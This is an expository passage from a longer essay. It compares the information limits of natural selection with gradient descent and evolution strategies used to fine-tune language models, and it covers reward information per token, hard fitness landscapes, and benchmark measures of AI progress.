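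An undated essay, *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, criticises both models. It argues that Worden neglects recombination and selection among sperm, which can remove harmful genes without any loss of offspring. Worden says that most of his 1995 paper was devoted to showing that the limit holds under sexual reproduction, though he admits that the mathematics was not rigorous. The essay describes MacKay's model as more convincing, but points out that it assumes random mating, and animals do not choose their mates at random.

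### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte ceiling

Selection also has to protect the information already in a genome from copying errors. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate how much information selection could protect in mammals.

He started from the same reasoning as Worden. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection can provide up to three bits of information. He put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit, since they have fewer offspring and many of the deaths are due to chance. He then used a principle biologists call "one mutation, one death". Each harmful mutation causes about one death on average, however mild it is, because milder mutations spread further before selection removes them.

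It seemed to follow that every meaningful letter of DNA needs the same amount of selection to preserve it. Copying spoils about one letter in 100 million per generation, so one bit of selection could preserve about 100 million letters. At two bits per letter, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

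Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument. With a 10% chance of mutation at each position, his simulated population preserved about 20 bits, where he had expected ten. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the essay, rewrote the program to run faster. With 1,000 individuals, 1,000 positions and a mutation rate of 0.5%, the simulated population kept about 947 positions intact, while Yudkowsky's rule predicted about 200. At higher mutation rates, Wei Dai found that the number of intact positions was proportional to 1/u², where u is the mutation rate, instead of 1/u.

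*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, explains what went wrong. A single death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death. Suppose the average individual carries 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of ten. If the worse half of the population dies, the average falls by about eight, which offsets eight new mutations per individual in each generation. If the average is 10,000, selection can offset about 80. The number of mutations that selection removes thus grows as the square root of the number present, so halving the mutation rate lets selection protect four times as many positions.

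Sexual reproduction is essential to this because it keeps producing some children with unusually many harmful mutations and others with unusually few. In the simulations, the least fit half always died. Real animals often die for reasons unrelated to their genes, so selection is less efficient in nature.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, which was his own contribution, but he kept the idea of a speed limit. He thought a gain of about one bit per generation fit well with how long evolution had taken, and he saw no sign of species gaining thousands of bits per generation. He also noted that the human genome had turned out to contain only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. This fits his ceiling, but the genome also contains regulatory DNA. Hledík and colleagues estimated that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection. That could be up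 to 450 million letters, though many of them probably carry less than two bits each.

During the discussion, Wei Dai proposed a puzzle that shows how one bit can improve many positions at once. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions without knowing any of the answers. Bob has seen the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he tells her the answer to one question, she can expect to get 50.5 right. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she can expect to get about 54 right. By the formula for stored information, 100 answers that are each 54% likely to be right contain about half a bit in total, which is less than the one bit Bob sent.

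Although the puzzle explains how one generation of selection can improve many positions while adding little information, it does not explain how a population could gain six bits per generation for 33 generations. It therefore could not settle the dispute between Worden and MacKay.

### The general bound

The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved in 2022 covers both asexual and sexual populations:

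information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents.

Suppose the parent of each offspring is chosen by lottery. Without selection, every individual has the same chance of being drawn, and with selection, fitter individuals have a higher chance. C is the difference between these two lotteries in bits, calculated with the formula for stored information. It is only about 0.00016 bits if half the beetles carry a variant with a 3% advantage, but one bit if half the population cannot breed at all.

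A new generation of N offspring requires N draws, or 2N if selection affects both parents. The information from separate draws adds up, so the bound grows with population size. In the simulation with 100 creatures, half the children died before breeding, so the bound is about 200 bits per generation. The creatures gained six bits per generation, which is well within this general bound but exceeds Worden's bound.

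How close a population gets to this upper bound depends on the strength of selection. For example, a new variant in an asexual population of 100 has a 1% chance of reaching fixation by drift alone. A fitness advantage of about 0.8% doubles that chance. To make fixation certain, selection would have to prevent every individual except the single carrier from breeding.

| Chance of fixation | Information gained | Total cost of selection | Bits per unit of cost |
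|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from 1% to 2% | 0.0056 bits | About 0.00006 | Nearly 100 |
| Raised from 1% to 100% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 | 1 |

About 1,200 weakly selected variants would together supply slightly more information than the strongly selected one, at a total cost of 0.07 instead of 6.6. Weak selection is more efficient because drift would eventually have fixed or eliminated each variant anyway, and selection only changes the odds of each outcome. Strong selection also makes the variant spread much faster than drift would, which accounts for much of the cost but doesn't increase the information the population ends up with.

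The earlier limits were too strict because Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations. In a model without chance, selection has to carry a variant to fixation by itself, as in the second row of the table, which gives one bit per unit of cost whatever the population size. Including chance raises the maximum to N bits per unit of cost.

*The “New Synthesis”* (2022) gives a similar explanation. A species can produce only so many young, which limits the variation in reproduction that selection can use. If selection uses all of it on a few genes, those genes change quickly but nothing else does. The expected number of favourable changes is highest when selection acts very weakly on each of a very large number of genes. The paper adds that spreading selection out works less well if the effect of each gene depends on the others in irregular ways.

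### A simulation with 1,000 sites

A site that selection barely affects is of little use by itself. To test whether many such sites could be useful together, Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Each site had a good and a bad variant, and the good one raised fitness by 1%. Recombination mixed the sites freely, and each site had a 0.05% chance of mutating per generation.

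Each individual started with about 500 good variants. Selection gradually raised that number until mutation and drift offset further gains. Each site then held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having a good variant about two thirds of the time. But the total number of good variants was far higher than drift alone would ever produce, and selection had stored 88 bits in that total.

Maintaining those 88 bits had a cost of only 0.0012 per generation, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. With strong selection at each site, the same mutation rate would allow about 1,400 bits per unit of cost. These figures, like Yudkowsky's calculation, are for maintaining information against mutation, not for gaining it. The population stopped gaining information once it reached the balance, but the cost continued every generation.

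The result depends on recombination and weak selection. Without recombination, the simulated populations maintained less information at any given cost. Strong selection made the sites interfere with one another, and very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection.

For species with large populations and low mutation rates, the formula for weak selection gives a ceiling far above the size of the genome. Hledík and colleagues say that more work is needed before anyone can estimate how much useful information a real genome contains, and that other factors probably matter more than this ceiling. But their result means that the small number of offspring mammals have is no longer a good reason to expect a figure like 25 megabytes.

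### Regret and the efficiency of selection

In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) found that the model behind Kimura's limit was also inconsistent with selection experiments on *E. coli*. They argue that the inconsistency comes from how the model measures the cost of selection.

Biologists had criticised the idea of such a cost long before, because a population that evolves a useful trait is better off than one that does not. The cost appears only in comparison with an imaginary population that had the trait from the start. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein wrote that it arises because natural selection is "less efficient than divine intervention". The imaginary population is easy to define if one variant is always best, but much harder to define if conditions change.

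McGee and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure called regret from machine learning theory. Regret is how much worse a learner does over time than it would have done with the best fixed choice, judged in hindsight. For a population, the fixed choice is a mix of types that stays constant through the same sequence of conditions.

Suppose that in three years out of four, green beetles leave two offspring each and brown beetles leave one, and that in the fourth year the numbers are reversed. A population that always had the right colour would double four times in four years. The best fixed mix of colours is all green, which doubles only three times. A real population that starts with equal numbers of each colour has eight green beetles and two brown ones for every original pair after four years. It has grown fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings. Regret is measured against the best fixed mix,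 so the fourth doubling does not count, and this population's regret is 3 minus 2.3, or about 0.7 bits.

McGee and colleagues prove that the information a population gains cannot exceed its regret, and report that experiments confirmed their bounds. The proof holds however conditions change, and also when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. In this form, Kimura's basic insight still holds. A population that gains information by selection must go through a period in which it is less fit than one that already has that information.

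Regret compares the growth of an evolving population with that of an already adapted one, while the 2022 bound concerns how far selection can shift the probabilities of a population's possible futures away from what drift would produce. The regret result therefore does not restore the limit of one bit per generation. In a finite population, many slight shifts can store a lot of information with little selection, as in the simulation with 1,000 sites.

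McGee and colleagues also show that selection is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem that evolving populations face. In learning theory, this usually means that an algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero as quickly as any algorithm can guarantee. The beetles illustrate how average regret can approach zero. As the four-year cycle repeats, green beetles take over and the total regret approaches one bit but never exceeds it, so the average over 1,000 years is at most a thousandth of a bit per year.

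Green beetles were there from the start in the example, so selection only had to make them more common. It may seem surprisingly efficient at this, given that it needs hundreds of generations to spread a useful variant. We can infer little from this kind of optimality about how long a population must wait for a useful type to arise, or whether one ever will.

### Two million years of human ancestry

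Worden estimates that the human brain grew to its present size over about two million years, which is 80,000 generations at 25 years each. (He writes 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long.) Under his assumptions, selection adds at most one bit per generation, so it could have added at most about 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, in that time. This limit covers every human trait, from walking to digestion.

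As an illustration, Worden assumes that the brain gains a tenth of a bit per generation. Over the roughly 100 million generations since animals first had complex brains, that adds up to 10 million bits. The last 80,000 generations would have supplied 8,000 of them, or less than a tenth of a percent. He concludes that the human brain has very little design of its own and consists mostly of the same kinds of circuits as other primate brains, but more of them.

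The looser bound gives a much higher estimate. Hledík and colleagues calculate that under this bound, a species with an effective population size of 10,000 could gain 600 million bits in a million generations, or 600 bits per generation, with a cost of selection of only 0.03 per generation.

| Assumed maximum rate | Maximum over 80,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per generation (Worden's illustration for the brain) | 8,000 bits, or 1 kilobyte |
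| 1 bit per generation | 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes |
| 600 bits per generation (Hledík and colleagues) | 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes |

Hledík and colleagues think a gain this large is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient at adding information, and because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. Their bound also leaves out the wait for useful mutations, so the last row is an upper limit, not an estimate of how much human ancestors gained. It shows that the number of generations alone does not rule out a large amount of new brain design, contrary to what Worden believes.

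MacKay's rate would have allowed even more, but it could not have lasted. Worden puts the human genome at around 100 million bits, so the square root rule gives up to about 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection would have settled the whole genome after 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years.

### Why these bits do not measure the size of a model

A language model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 billion bits, which is two million times the 80,000 bits. This comparison might suggest that AI companies already put far more information into their models than evolution put into the human brain.

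The size of a file, however, measures how much information it could contain. The same model takes up 160 billion bits before training, when its parameters are random numbers. A genome also has room for much more information than selection has put there. For a model, the figure corresponding to the information added by selection would be how far training has narrowed down the possible parameter values, which can't be determined from the file's size.

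The 80,000 bits are also an addition to a brain that already worked, and a small addition can have large effects. An engineer can double the number of layers in a neural network by changing one number in its settings, which may add billions of parameters. Similarly, a few mutations that let brain cells divide for longer could add billions of neurons without specifying any of their connections. Those connections develop as the brain grows and learns, and the 80,000 bits don't include what a person learns.

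Even within the genome, the amount of useful DNA can exceed the number of bits that selection supplied. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared evolution to a programmer whose code is mostly random bits and bits that follow from earlier ones. The programmer may choose only a limited number of bits, but the finished program can depend on many more. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen in evolution. If copying duplicates a gene and a few mutations then give the second copy a new function, all of the copy's DNA becomes useful, although selection had to supply only those few changes.

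## Blind variation compared with gradient descent

Natural selection can only act on the variants that mutation happens to produce, while gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter before changing any. This difference is the strongest support for premise 3, the claim that machine learning lacks evolution's limits. But when mutations are small, selection provably moves in the same direction as gradient descent on average. Since 2025, researchers have also used random variation to tune language models with billions of parameters, sometimes with better results than the usual method.

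### All the slopes from one backward pass

An engineer can estimate how a network's error depends on a parameter by raising that parameter slightly, running the network again and measuring the change in error. With a billion parameters, estimating the gradient for a single step this way would take a billion and one runs, including the initial run with no parameters changed.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, finds all the slopes with one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. In the two-parameter network from the first section, the inputs were 1 and 2, the correct output was 5 and the initial output was 0. When the output is 0, the squared error changes at a rate of 2 × (0 − 5) = −10 per unit of output. The first input is 1, so raising w₁ raises the output by the same amount, and the slope for w₁ is −10. The second input is 2, so raising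 w₂ raises the output by twice as much, and the slope for w₂ is −20. The algorithm calculates the −10 once and uses it for both parameters.

In a network with many layers, the algorithm starts at the output and works back, reusing at each layer what it calculated for the layer after it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. Calculating the slopes for all billion parameters therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

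Natural selection has no equivalent of the backward pass used to compute gradients in machine learning. When a bird eats a beetle, the death does not show which of the beetle's genes contributed to it or what change would have saved the beetle.

### How well a random change lines up with the gradient

A change to n parameters can be represented as an arrow in n-dimensional space. Suppose one arrow of length 1 points in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and another of length 1 points in a random direction. The useful part of the random arrow is its component along the first one.

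To find the typical size of that component, we can choose axes so that the first lies along the best direction. The random arrow has length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of its n components add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square is 1/n on average, and the component along the best direction is typically about 1/√n in size. It is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way.

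| Number of parameters | Typical alignment | Angle to the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84° |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 89.94° |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 89.998° |

In a model with a billion parameters, a typical random change moves only about one part in 32,000 of its length along the gradient. Choosing the best of many random changes helps only a little. With 1,000 to choose from, that fraction rises about 3.2 times, to roughly one part in 10,000.

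The sideways movement can also do harm, because the slope changes as the parameters move. Suppose the error curves upwards equally in all directions. A step of length ℓ then reduces the error by about

gℓc − hℓ²/2

where g is the slope in the best direction, h is the curvature and c is the alignment. The best length is gc/h, which gives a reduction of g²c²/2h. For a gradient step c is 1, while for a typical random change in a helpful direction c² is about 1/n. A random change can therefore achieve only about 1/n of what a gradient step achieves, or a billionth in a network with a billion parameters. The disadvantage is a factor of √n if both methods take steps of the same length, and n if each takes steps of the best length on this kind of surface.

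### Why small mutations follow the gradient on average

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple form of selection. Their procedure adds a small random number to each parameter of a network and measures the error again. The strictest version keeps the change only if the error has not risen. A looser version sometimes keeps a change that raises the error, but is less likely to do so when the increase is larger.

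They proved that, for very small mutations, the average path of the parameters under either version follows the gradient. The looser version behaves on average like ordinary gradient descent, which moves faster where the slope is steeper. The strict version moves at the same average speed however steep the slope is. Both versions need only a single network that mutates repeatedly, not a population.

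The result also held approximately in tests with mutations of ordinary size. When a network with 90 parameters learned to reproduce a sine curve, individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The same happened in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The match worsened as the mutations got larger.

The mutations are equally likely to point in any direction, and the procedure favours those that reduce the error. Over very short distances, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the movement must lie along it on average. Almost any method that tries tiny random changes and favours the better ones will share this property, however slowly it works.

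A similar derivation works for a simplified model of natural selection, but only under demanding assumptions. Traits must vary continuously, and mutations must be equally likely in every direction and have tiny effects. The fitness of a trait must stay the same as the population and its surroundings change. Each mutation must spread or disappear before the next one arises, or recombination must let each succeed or fail independently of the others.

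None of these assumptions holds fully in real populations. DNA has four discrete letters, and some mutations are more common than others, which pushes evolution away from the gradient. Predators and parasites evolve too, so the direction that most increases fitness keeps changing.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) traces a version of the result to work by the geneticist Russell Lande in the 1970s, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. If a trait such as body weight follows a bell curve in a population, selection moves its average in the direction that raises the logarithm of mean fitness. The speed also depends on how much heritable variation the trait has, so a population may hardly move in a beneficial direction if its members barely differ along it.

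### The same direction at a different cost

The formulas from Whitelam's team also show how slowly the network moves on average. If each of the n parameters changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the mutation has a length of about σ√n. Under the strict version, average progress along the gradient is only σ/√(2π) per trial, so the network needs about √(2πn) trials to get as far as one gradient step of the same length as a mutation.

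In a network with a billion parameters, selection on random mutations needs about 79,000 trials to cover the distance of one gradient step. Each trial takes one forward pass, while a gradient step takes about as much computation as three, so selection needs about 26,000 times as much computation. The accepted mutations would also carry the network about 200 times as far sideways as forward. Keeping this drift from raising the error requires smaller mutations, which slow progress further.

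Averaging many random changes is more efficient than accepting or rejecting them one at a time. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the accuracy of such an average when the score changes in proportion to the parameters. For N random directions, each tested both forwards and backwards, the average squared error of the estimated gradient is

(n + 1)/N × the squared length of the true gradient

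With a billion parameters and 30 directions, the error is typically about 5,800 times as long as the gradient. Making the two equally long would take a billion directions. The noise in gradient descent comes from differences between the examples in a batch, so it does not automatically grow with the number of parameters.

Several groups have tuned billion-parameter models with 30 random changes at a time, which should be impossible by this calculation.

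### Evolution strategies before language models

The method they used belongs to a family of algorithms called evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s. An evolution strategy creates a population of slightly different copies of a network by adding random noise to its parameters, and gives each copy a score. In the common modern version, it then combines the results into one update:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (score × noise)

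Here α is the learning rate, and the scores are relative to the population's average. The update moves the parameters toward noise that led to a good score and away from noise that led to a bad one. It therefore uses information from the whole population, as gradient descent does with a batch, and no copy survives to the next round.

In 2017 a team at OpenAI led by Tim Salimans showed that this method could compete with reinforcement learning at Atari games and at controlling simulated robots. It generally needed more practice, but it was easy to spread over many processors. They only had to exchange scores, because each could recreate the others' noise from a shared list of random seeds.

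These networks had at most a few million parameters, and the populations were large. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts the population in the 2017 work at 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. With populations of either size, most researchers expected the method to become impractical for models a thousand times larger.

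Another study from 2017, which Qiu and colleagues cite, used an evolution strategy to train an image-recognition network with about three million parameters. With a large enough population, the results came close to those of ordinary gradient descent. But gradients are easy to calculate for this task, so a backward pass could have done the same work with less computation.

### Tuning large language models by random variation

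Qiu and colleagues used a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models, or train them further for a particular task. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, served as the comparison. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. PPO is an older algorithm that usually trains a second network to predict scores. All methods used the same number of training questions, counting repeats. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

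| Model and number of parameters | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
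| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning with every model, although the researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run and used the same settings for every evolutionary run. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than 20% of the training questions to match reinforcement learning's final result.

In a second experiment, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour was zero or very small. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy produced no nonsense in any run, even with no penalty. Its results also varied less from run to run, though there were only four runs for each setting.

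Countdown is a narrow test, and most of the models began with scores close to zero, so some of the gains may have come from learning to give answers in the required form. The comparison is also with reinforcement learning, which, like blind variation, does not have the gradient of the reward. It tries different answers and scores them, and its backward pass then computes how to make the high-scoring answers more likely, but not how to make an answer better than any it has tried.

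Qiu and colleagues think the difference comes from where the randomness enters. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses each token partly at random, so a 1,000-token answer contains 1,000 random choices, and the final score does not show which of them mattered. An evolution strategy varies the parameters once, and the model then gives its most likely answer, so the whole answer tests one random change. They cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number, and that of searching over actions with the fourth power of the task's length. Random changes to parameters could therefore work better when tasks are long enough, though that analysis would not have predicted success with billions of parameters and so few trials.

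### Larger populations and direct comparisons

Testing many copies of a large model is slow if every copy has its own random number for every parameter. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this with a method called EGGROLL. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, it makes the noise by multiplying two lists of 4,096 random numbers, so it needs 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The chips can do the main calculation with parameters shared by all the copies, then add a small correction for each. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations of copies.

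EGGROLL outperformed GRPO on RWKV-7, a type of language model that needs little memory for each conversation and so leaves room for many copies. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35% of Countdown problems after training with EGGROLL and 23% after GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with EGGROLL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In that test, EGGROLL ran 8,192 attempts at once, while GRPO could fit only 256. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, so much of EGGROLL's advantage may come from how well it uses the memory on a chip.

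A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 12 hours of EGGROLL training on 32 chips. There was no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory.

EGGROLL's simplified noise loses very little accuracy, according to Kaya and Hashemi. For a block 4,096 parameters wide, the noise adds 0.098% to the squared error of the estimated gradient. Their version also doesn't need to test each random change both forwards and backwards. In about 29 hours, it updated a 14-billion-parameter model 523 times, compared with 200 for EGGROLL, and the model then solved 52.8% of a set of harder mathematics problems instead of 44.7%. They compared their version only with EGGROLL, not with reinforcement learning.

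The closest comparison with gradient descent itself comes from pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. All of the model's parameters were whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of similar size trained by gradient descent with the same batch size, but it used about 180 times as many chip-hours. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used a basic form of gradient descent that language model developers seldom use, so the comparison does not isolate the difference in efficiency between the two methods.

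A population of two did much worse than the larger ones trained on the same text. Pretraining therefore seems to need large populations, while a population of 30 can be enough for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also got nearly all their abilities from earlier training by gradient descent.

### Why a population of 30 can be enough

Qiu and colleagues did not know why such a small population worked, but suggested that fine-tuning might depend on only a few of the billions of available directions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) gives an explanation that fits this idea.

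In blind variation, each update moves the parameters some distance along the gradient and much farther in random directions. The average movement along the gradient is the same for any population size. A larger population reduces the random movement, but this helps only where that movement would have lowered the score. In most directions, the score of a large trained model barely changes, so its parameters can move a long way without harm.

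Suppose moving along the gradient raises the score by 1 point, and random movement with a population of one lowers it by 10 points. The loss from random movement is inversely proportional to the population size, N, so the net gain is 1 − 10/N.

| Population | Net gain per update |
|---|---|
| 5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Increasing the population from 30 to 1,000 takes 33 times as many trials but raises the gain by only half. The calculation depends on the total curvature, not the number of parameters. Total curvature can be small even in a network with a billion parameters if the score is nearly flat in most directions.

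*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* tested this on a language model learning to solve Sudoku and a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. It took copies of each at several points during training and measured how much a single update improved them at different population sizes. As predicted, the improvement rose with population size and then levelled off.

The 5,800-fold error from the earlier calculation is therefore mostly harmless. It would be fatal if the error surface curved equally in all directions, as in the example that gave a disadvantage of n. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a surface with constant curvature in each direction, where the random spread of the parameters is inversely proportional to the population size and widest in the directions that curve least.

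Organisms benefit from flat directions too, since most mutations have no effect on fitness. But a mutation usually changes a single position in the genome, so a mutation at an irrelevant position gives no useful information. An evolution strategy changes all the parameters in every trial, so each trial gives some information about the directions that matter.

### Bits per token and bits per attempt

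Gradient descent can only follow the slope of a measured error, and some training methods measure far more than others. In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and then receives the correct one. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, that token supplies at most −log₂ p bits of new information, which is two bits when p is 25%. At an average of two bits per token, a million tokens of text supply up to two million bits.

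A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, however long the attempt was. It supplies that much only if the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is q, the average information per attempt is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The table assumes attempts of 10,000 tokens each, so a million tokens contain 100 attempts.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens |
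|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |

Even at a 50% success rate, pretraining supplies 20,000 times as much information per token. At 1%, the ratio is about 250,000.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab made this argument in 2025 to explain one of their experiments. They trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with about three million parameters worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's parameters, which is consistent with that limit. Patel argued later that year that reinforcement learning is even less efficient when success is rare, as the lower rows of the table show. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy added that the reward applies to the whole attempt,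 so a correct answer also reinforces any mistaken steps the model took to reach it.

The main weakness of the argument is that counting bits treats them all as equally useful. Much of the information in a page of text concerns names, spelling and word choice, while a reward concerns the specific ability the developer wants. A few bits of reward can be enough to select a skill that the model already has but seldom uses.

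The number of bits in the rewards does not limit what a system can work out for itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go from 4.9 million games against itself. The results of those games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, yet the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind gave it the rules, so it could search through possible moves and learn from the results at every turn. This worked because a computer can simulate Go exactly, but a program that runs a business or a laboratory has no such simulator.

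A single pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, but developers can get more from an attempt by scoring individual steps, as with the value functions that Sutskever described, or by having a stronger model judge every token. They can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time.

Reinforcement learning therefore comes closest to sharing selection's handicap when a task is long, success is rare, and only the final result counts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, because no attempt did better than the others. This may be why GRPO hardly improved the smallest Qwen model, which started at 0.1%.

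An evolution strategy that scores each copy on pass-or-fail questions has a similar limit. If each of 30 copies answers 200 questions, each score is a whole number from 0 to 200, which carries less than eight bits of information. Together, the 30 scores supply at most about 230 bits per update, which is within the wide range of estimates for one generation of biological selection.

Even in the worst case, reinforcement learning is less blind than mutation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that chose at random would produce a particular 20-token answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A pretrained model may produce it once in a hundred attempts, because it has learned from text which answers are plausible. The backward pass then uses each success to adjust all the parameters. Without pretraining, the backward pass would help little, because there would be no successes to learn from.

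### When even a local peak is out of reach

All these comparisons concern how fast a process improves, but a process could also get stuck. Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, where the height of each possible genotype is its fitness. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. Many biologists assumed that a population in a constant environment would reach such a peak fairly soon and stop there.

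In 2019 the theorist Artem Kaznatcheev used the theory of computation to show that a population can take extremely long to reach a fitness peak. He first considered landscapes with only mild interaction between genes, where no two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial once the other is present. Such a landscape has a single peak, and from any starting point there is a short uphill route to it that changes each gene at most once. Yet Kaznatcheev constructed examples in which a population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the number of steps doubled with every two genes, for instance, a landscape with 100 genes could require about 10¹⁵ steps.

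Landscapes with stronger interactions can be harder still. On some of them, every uphill route from certain starting points is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev also showed that finding a local peak belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can always solve. If they are right, neither a larger population nor recombination would help in the worst cases. Those cases would be hard even for a programmer with a complete description of the landscape, so the difficulty would not be due to evolution's blindness.

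He suggested that this could explain why some populations, such as Lenski's bacteria, keep improving in a constant environment. The bacteria fit the theory, but they would also keep improving if they had many small improvements left to find. The result concerns the hardest possible fitness landscapes, and nobody knows how common these are in nature.

Gradient descent does not avoid the problem completely. In 2021 John Fearnley and colleagues proved a related result: for smooth functions on a bounded region, finding a point where gradient descent would stop is as hard as a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with only two variables. The difficulty appears when the answer has to be extremely precise.

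For a smooth error with limited curvature, gradient descent can reach a point where the slope is below a chosen value ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Making the slope ten times smaller therefore takes at most about 100 times as many steps. The number of steps does not depend directly on how many parameters there are.

Selection has a comparable limit. If the highest possible fitness is 1,000 times the starting value and every successful mutation raises fitness by at least 0.1%, there can be at most about 6,900 such mutations in sequence, and any further improvements must be smaller. On a hard landscape, the exponentially long part of the climb therefore consists mostly of improvements too small to matter much.

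Developers can stop a training run once further improvement is no longer worth the computation, so they do not need to reach an exact resting point. Kaznatcheev's result is therefore a poor reason to expect machine learning to outpace evolution. The limit it describes applies to both processes in principle, but it may have little effect on how quickly either produces something useful.

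## What limits the pace of machine learning

Gradient descent is not blind in the way mutation is, but the forecast also needs premise 4, that machine learning has no limits of its own that slow it to a comparable degree. The number of gradient steps that computers take per second does not predict the measured pace of AI, so that pace must depend on more than the speed of iteration.

### Measured progress

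The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

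METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. The report gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven. Calculating from those two models alone gives a little over three months, so the estimate depends on which models are included.

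The measure has also become less reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. It then gave Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The horizons therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

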